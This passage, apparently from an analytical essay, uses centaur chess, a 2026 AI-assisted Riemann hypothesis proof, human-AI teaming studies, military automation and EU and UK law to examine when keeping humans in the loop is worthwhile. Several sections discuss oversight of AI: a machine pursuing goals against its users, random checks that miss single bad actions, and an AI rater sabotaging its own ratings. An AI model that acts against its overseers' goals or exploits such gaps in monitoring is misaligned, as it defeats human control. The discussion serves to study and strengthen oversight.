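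Whether the centaur phase in chess lasted a decade depends on when one takes it to have started and ended. The first major freestyle tournament was in 2005, and by 2014 the centaurs' lead was small enough to be due to chance, which gives nine years. One could also count from 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, until an unaided engine first won a major freestyle event ahead of a strong centaur field. That happened in 2006 or, if Zor_Champ had human help that year, in 2017, which gives nine or twenty years.

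Gwern estimated that people could usefully assist Go programs for a year at most. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 but lost one game after misjudging its position, and Gwern conceded that a player as strong as Lee might have caught such mistakes. By the time a stronger version beat Ke Jie in May 2017, people seemed too far behind to help. The estimate is an inference from how well the programs played, and no games between human-machine teams and unaided programs support it.

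The economist Arnold Kling had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. In *Computers win the race*, a response to Cowen's statement about AlphaZero, he argued that once a computer comes close to human ability, one should bet on it becoming much better within a few years, because people improve slowly. He expected the same of self-driving cars. One of his readers commented that progress can also slow down near the goal, like a runner who covers half the remaining distance each minute. Someone replied that Paul Samuelson's textbook had once shown that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one by 1985.

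Kling's prediction about cars has held up fairly well, though progress has been slower than "a few years" suggests. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) writes that millions of people have now ridden in self-driving cars, and that these are much safer than cars with human drivers. But Kling's argument is about machines overtaking people, and a machine that is far better than a person can still benefit from that person's help. Chess engines were in this position when Cowen was writing about the tournaments of 2005–2008. Predicting when the help stops being useful also requires knowing how quickly the machine's remaining mistakes become too rare or too subtle for people to correct.

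Gwern also accused Cowen and Kasparov of encouraging complacency. This is only partly fair to Cowen. His book predicts that the need for human partners will eventually fade, and he publicly expected the flip point soon afterward. But he also wrote in 2013 that judging between programs showed how humans would add insight "for a long time to come", and his career advice depends on the middle stage lasting. The criticism fits Kasparov better, since he was still confident in centaur teams in 2017.

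A LessWrong user, norswap, objected that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to the whole range of human work. Gwern replied a few years later that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have written books generalizing from such games when they liked the result. Gwern's complaint about consistency is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the pessimistic generalization is sound. If chess is a poor guide to other work, we can't infer from it that centaur phases there will be short either.

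Gwern added that Cowen "no longer brings it up." That would have been wrong in December 2018, when Gwern first commented, because Cowen discussed chess teams on his blog that month. It was more plausible by the time of the reply, around 2021. The 2018 post is Cowen's latest known discussion of the teams, and his 2026 chapter discusses chess without mentioning them. However, he posts every day, so a brief later mention could easily have gone unnoticed.

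Developers' choices may also affect how long people remain useful. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI can be developed to replace people or to make teams of people and models more capable, and that too much research aims at replacement. In chess, engine developers competed almost entirely on playing strength. Nobody knows how much longer centaurs would have lasted if developers had worked as hard on engines that explained their moves, but a better explanation helps a team win only when it lets the person correct a mistake.

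### Mathematics as a test in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of norswap's objection because the number of possible approaches to a problem is unlimited. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the work to a similar situation in the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

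Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, so the work took about six weeks. The argument came to rely on a branch of number theory that he says he had not mastered. It needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He released the proof only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, because he did not yet understand enough of the surrounding mathematics to write it up properly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four machine checks of all or part of the 17 million lines found no errors.

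At the start, this looks like a centaur with a strong human partner. By the end, Alpöge still decided what to publish, but he could no longer judge many of the steps himself and relied on Lean to check them. A chess player who overrules an engine has no such check and learns whether the decision was right only from the rest of the game.

An earlier attempt at the same problem involved much less human guidance. Jared Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis and then mostly sent it encouragement, according to MindStudio. Claude didn't find a proof, but it raised a lower bound in a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and Anthropic says Alpöge and his colleague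 Ralph Furman examined them.

Alpöge's expertise probably contributed to the difference between the two results through his choice of approach, since Anthropic had not expected the techniques from the earlier attempt to lead to a proof. But the comparison doesn't show how much he added, because these are single attempts, months apart, and the model and the amount of computing may have changed between them. To measure his contribution, Anthropic would have to give the later model the same problem and the same resources, with no human help beyond encouragement.

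In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them, with almost no human help after each problem was set. The release doesn't show whether mathematicians could have raised that rate by guiding the same model, as Alpöge guided Claude.

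Together, these cases weaken the objection that human help stops adding value only in closed games such as chess. But in mathematics, as in chess, a machine can reliably check whether it has succeeded. A chess program learns from the result of the game, and an AI model can check its proof in Lean. Most economics papers have no comparable test, which may be part of why the AI-written ones contained so many severe errors.

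Mathematicians still have to understand the results. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining and simplifying proofs. AI is already helping with this too. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to the proof with Claude and two other AI systems, although the guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove outright.

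The writer Dan Davies expects people to keep the job of finding new mathematical problems. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) guesses that if AI soon solves most of the problems that mathematicians now find interesting, progress will slow to the pace at which people discover new ones. Machines could also pose problems to each other, but he finds it hard to see the point if no human understands the question or the answer. His argument depends on what people want from mathematics, so even if he is right, a mathematician may not make the machine any better at proving theorems.

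## What the chess case says about keeping a human in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must review, approve or be able to stop a machine's decision before it takes effect. People usually give one of two reasons for doing this. The performance reason is that decisions will be better if a person takes part. The authority reason is that a person should set the goals, be able to refuse or stop an action, and answer for the result, even if the machine decides better on average.

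Chess is evidence about performance. Once a human partner no longer improves the moves, or makes them worse, performance can't justify keeping the human in the loop. The same goes for any field in which people's corrections do more harm than good. But the authority to decide doesn't depend on being the better judge. A patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon knows more and is right to recommend it.

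### Why chess doesn't test authority

The rules of chess fix the goal, and the player and the engine both work toward it. An engine can misjudge a position, but the score it displays is its best estimate, and it never recommends a weak move to serve some other goal. A centaur player therefore only has to watch for mistakes. Someone who oversees an advanced AI system also has to consider whether the system is pursuing what people want, and freestyle chess offers no experience of that.

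Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the machine is so good that a person can no longer correct its ordinary mistakes. But in a share p of cases it proposes something that goes against its users' goals. A reviewer catches a share c of these, and each catch avoids a loss L. The reviewer also wrongly blocks a share f of the good actions, at a cost b each time, and spends time worth k on every action. The reviewer is worth having if:

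- p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × b + k

In chess the chance of a bad action (p) is zero, so the reviewer takes up time and sometimes blocks good moves without preventing any losses. Suppose instead that 1 in 10,000 actions is bad, each bad action loses $1 million (L), and the reviewer catches half of them (c). The reviewer then saves an average of $50 per action. If the reviewer's time costs $10 per action, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 1 percent of good actions at $100 each, the total cost is about $11 per action. The reviewer is well worth having, despite contributing nothing useful in nearly every case. But if the reviewer catches only 5 percent of the bad actions, the saving falls to $5, which is less than the cost.

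The power to stop a machine is of little use to a person who can't tell when to stop it. But the right to set the goals and the duty to answer for the result don't depend on c.

### Experiments outside chess

In most fields, machines are not as far ahead of people as they are in chess, so keeping a human in the loop may still improve performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

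Human-AI teams did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan. Where the AI was stronger, giving people the final decision made the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and adding people lowered the accuracy.

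Most of those systems predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

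That is a larger shortfall than in 2024, but it isn't good evidence that people have become more of a burden. The studies vary widely, and the few that tested the AI alone may be unusual. The measure is also slightly biased against teams, because the higher-scoring partner in each experiment probably had some luck, and the team has to beat that score. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies both show a shortfall.

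Teams of people and AI came closer to beating the better partner working alone when each handled different parts of a task. This fits chess, where most of what humans still contributed in 2014 came from the opening. But the finding is exploratory, and experimenters may have divided the work only in tasks that were easy to divide.

The evidence from medicine is more favorable to people. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than physicians or models, whether alone or in groups. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and models making systematically different errors, which cancel out.

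A group benefits when its members make different errors. If three diagnosticians are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if they all go wrong on the same cases. A weaker partner can therefore improve a group, provided it makes its mistakes on different cases from the other members.

This supports consulting physicians to improve performance, but not giving one of them the last word. The method pools answers, so no physician reads a model's diagnosis and decides whether to overrule it. It also wasn't tested in a randomized trial with real patients, and whoever wrote the cases had already done part of a doctor's work by selecting the relevant facts. Supporting the role of Cowen's scan reader, who earns a living by correcting the program, would require evidence from people who review a program's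 answers and decide when to overrule them.

The clearest case of people improving on a stronger AI comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine did the same. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They accepted its verdict where confidence was above 62 percent and used the people's majority verdict on the remaining 280 sentences.

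| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent. Having people decide those sentences raises accuracy on the whole set by their share of the set multiplied by people's lead on them, which is 280/1,918 × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The same figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92 percent of the time and people about 82 percent. If people had decided every sentence, overall accuracy would have been seven points lower than with the AI alone.

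The researchers chose the 62 percent threshold because it was among the best performers on the same sentences they used to test it. This slightly inflates the result, although many other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The gain will shrink as the AI improves, unless people remain better than the AI at some group of cases and the system can still identify those cases.

### Reviewers who approve everything

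Keeping a human in the loop may not preserve human authority. A person who can't judge a machine's choices may approve all of them, which leaves the machine in control even if the rules put the person in charge. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that many military teams will end up this way. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine makes the decisions and people carry them out.

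Sparrow and Henschke's argument begins with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much once it has proved generally reliable. A soldier whose targeting system has usually been right will rarely contradict it. If the system also draws on sensor data the soldier can't see, contradicting it may get people killed. The soldier gradually comes to treat its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this has already happened with a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, even though a person has to authorize each engagement.

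The DeepMind experiment shows the same tendency in people who were not under fire. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged wrongly. The researchers had warned them in several places that the information might be misleading.

Competition makes the problem worse. Sparrow and Henschke expect faster weapons to leave people less and less time to decide, so an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. RAND's *Killer Robots* (2016) argued on similar grounds that US leaders shouldn't completely give up full autonomy in favor of human-machine teaming, because an opponent might adopt full autonomy. Chess players saw a milder effect of time pressure in 2006, when unaided engines did better under a shorter time limit.

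One reply is that a person can usefully stop a machine without having better judgment than it does on average. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not have detected missiles better than the satellites, but he considered how a nuclear war was likely to start, which the system did not take into account.

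The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre tells this story in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published in February 2016 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He also gives a less encouraging case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft with people in the loop both times. The people failed to prevent the first error in each case, but they quickly regained control and halted the system. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous battery might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

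Another reply is to have people review fewer decisions and spend longer on each. The DeepMind result shows that this can work, but sending people the cases in which the machine is least confident mainly improves performance. A machine with the wrong goals may be entirely confident about an action that people would want to stop. Reviewers who want to keep authority over the machine should choose cases by their potential harm, or at random.

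Random checks are good at catching repeated faults but likely to miss single ones. Suppose a reviewer examines 5 percent of actions and recognizes half of the bad ones they examine. Any one bad action has a 2.5 percent chance of being caught. If the machine repeats the bad action 100 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. An action that can do irreversible damage the first time therefore needs review before it takes effect.

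AI can also help the reviewer, depending on which parts of its work the reviewer sees. In the DeepMind study, nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work and a tenth worked unaided. Only the search results together with selected quotations clearly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent for individual raters. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI's own verdict was correct, and did no detectable harm where the verdict was wrong.

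In a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as the reviewers do.

Neither kind of help slows down a competitor, which would take a rule that binds everyone. Scharre points out that stock exchanges can halt trading when automated programs drive prices down too fast, because a regulator has authority over the traders, while nobody can pause a war that way. The competition objection is therefore much stronger for weapons than for hiring or lending, where a government can impose the same delay on every firm.

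### Centaur warfighting

The best-known attempt to apply the centaur model outside chess was military, and it began as an argument about performance. In November 2015, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told a defense forum that Deep Blue's victory had been less important than the amateurs' win in the 2005 freestyle tournament, according to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015). He used the term "human-machine teaming." Two days later, Scharre used the name "centaur warfighting" in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) and wrote that mixed teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well."

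The results of the 2014 Freestyle Battle had already cast doubt on that claim about chess. Work also made exceptions for cyberattacks and for missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound, which leave a person no time to contribute. In 2016, he said the Pentagon aimed to enhance human control of its forces, not to replace it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Scharre's 2016 report separates the two reasons for keeping a human in the loop, performance and authority, more carefully than the slogan does. He lists three roles for a person who operates a weapon. The person makes the weapon work accurately as its essential operator, judges whether using force is justified as a moral agent, and can halt the weapon as a fail-safe if it malfunctions or circumstances change. The first role concerns performance, and the other two mainly concern authority.

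One of his examples combines all three. In 1999, an American weapons officer over Kosovo was guiding a missile toward a suspected radar site when the outline of a church appeared on the screen. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. A machine might learn to tell a church from a radar site more reliably than the officer did. Someone would still have to decide beforehand which buildings the machine must spare, and what military gain could justify hitting one.

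Scharre used chess to support the whole scheme, but it supports only the role of operator, and he knew it might not always do so. In a footnote citing Cowen's 2013 post on the flip point, he wrote that as computers improved, one would expect people to stop adding value no matter how much time they had. By June 2023, he thought chess had reached that stage. "The human just gets in the way," he told Sparrow on the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023). He then asked whether people should keep some tasks even if machines could do them. Sparrow offered his own example, that no country should start a war because a machine chose to.

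That is a better foundation for the proposal, but it requires more of the people involved. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had already set out conditions: operators must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to know that an attack is lawful, and be properly trained with a weapon designed for control. An officer who approves every target on a list does not meet any of these conditions just by pressing the button. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this the most pressing ethical risk of military AI, because commanders may use the system as an excuse to give up responsibility.

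The performance claim still appears in military writing. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* cites Scharre and promises faster and more accurate strategic decisions. That may be true of planning staffs today, but testing it requires comparing them with the AI working alone.

### European law and the British proposal

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article relies mainly on the overseer's authority, since the power to override and stop a system applies even when the system is more accurate than the overseer. It also relies partly on the overseer's performance, because it assumes that the overseer will notice errors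 that matter.

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight doesn't yet apply. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would delay. Systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the deadline is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

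Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The DeepMind raters had that kind of warning and still relied too much on the AI. A provider who takes the article seriously would have to plant errors and test whether overseers catch them while working at their normal speed.

The British government's argument for human control is almost entirely about who should have authority over AI. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its first guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape the technology's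 future. He didn't claim that people make better decisions than machines, so the history of centaur chess doesn't weaken his argument.

His difficulty is that people may not be able to tell when a system is going wrong. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to him the day before, saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that today's methods have "significant limitations". If so, developers can't assume that a model is honest, as chess players could with their engines, which makes human control more important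 but harder to exercise. An international agreement could at least address the competition objection, because a country that keeps people in charge would lose less to rivals who had promised to do the same.

### People as overseers of stronger models

Jain and colleagues' wider aim is amplified oversight, their term for using AI to help people supervise systems that may surpass them. They give three reasons for expecting people to remain necessary, and only the first depends on performance, which is what their experiment tests.

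The first reason is that people may keep some complementary abilities, since an AI that is better overall can still do unexpectedly badly on particular problems. This kind of advantage disappeared in chess and could disappear in fact-checking too. The second reason is that human values change, and people are right by definition about what they want. An AI may predict their answers well, but it can't know what they will want in an entirely new situation without asking them. The third reason is trust. A more capable AI rater might sabotage the rating process, and institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people but very little with dishonest machines.

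The second reason is the strongest case for human authority, but it supports authority over goals much better than authority over individual decisions. People may know exactly what they want and still be unable to tell whether a complicated financial plan would achieve it. Most of the decisions that governments want people to control have no equivalent of the proof checker that Alpöge relied on.

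Jain and colleagues expect people to move from rating individual answers to training and evaluating the AI raters, and perhaps to writing the rules those raters apply. That would save people a lot of time. But people who only write rules no longer see the cases, so someone still has to examine enough of them to find out whether the AI raters are following the rules.
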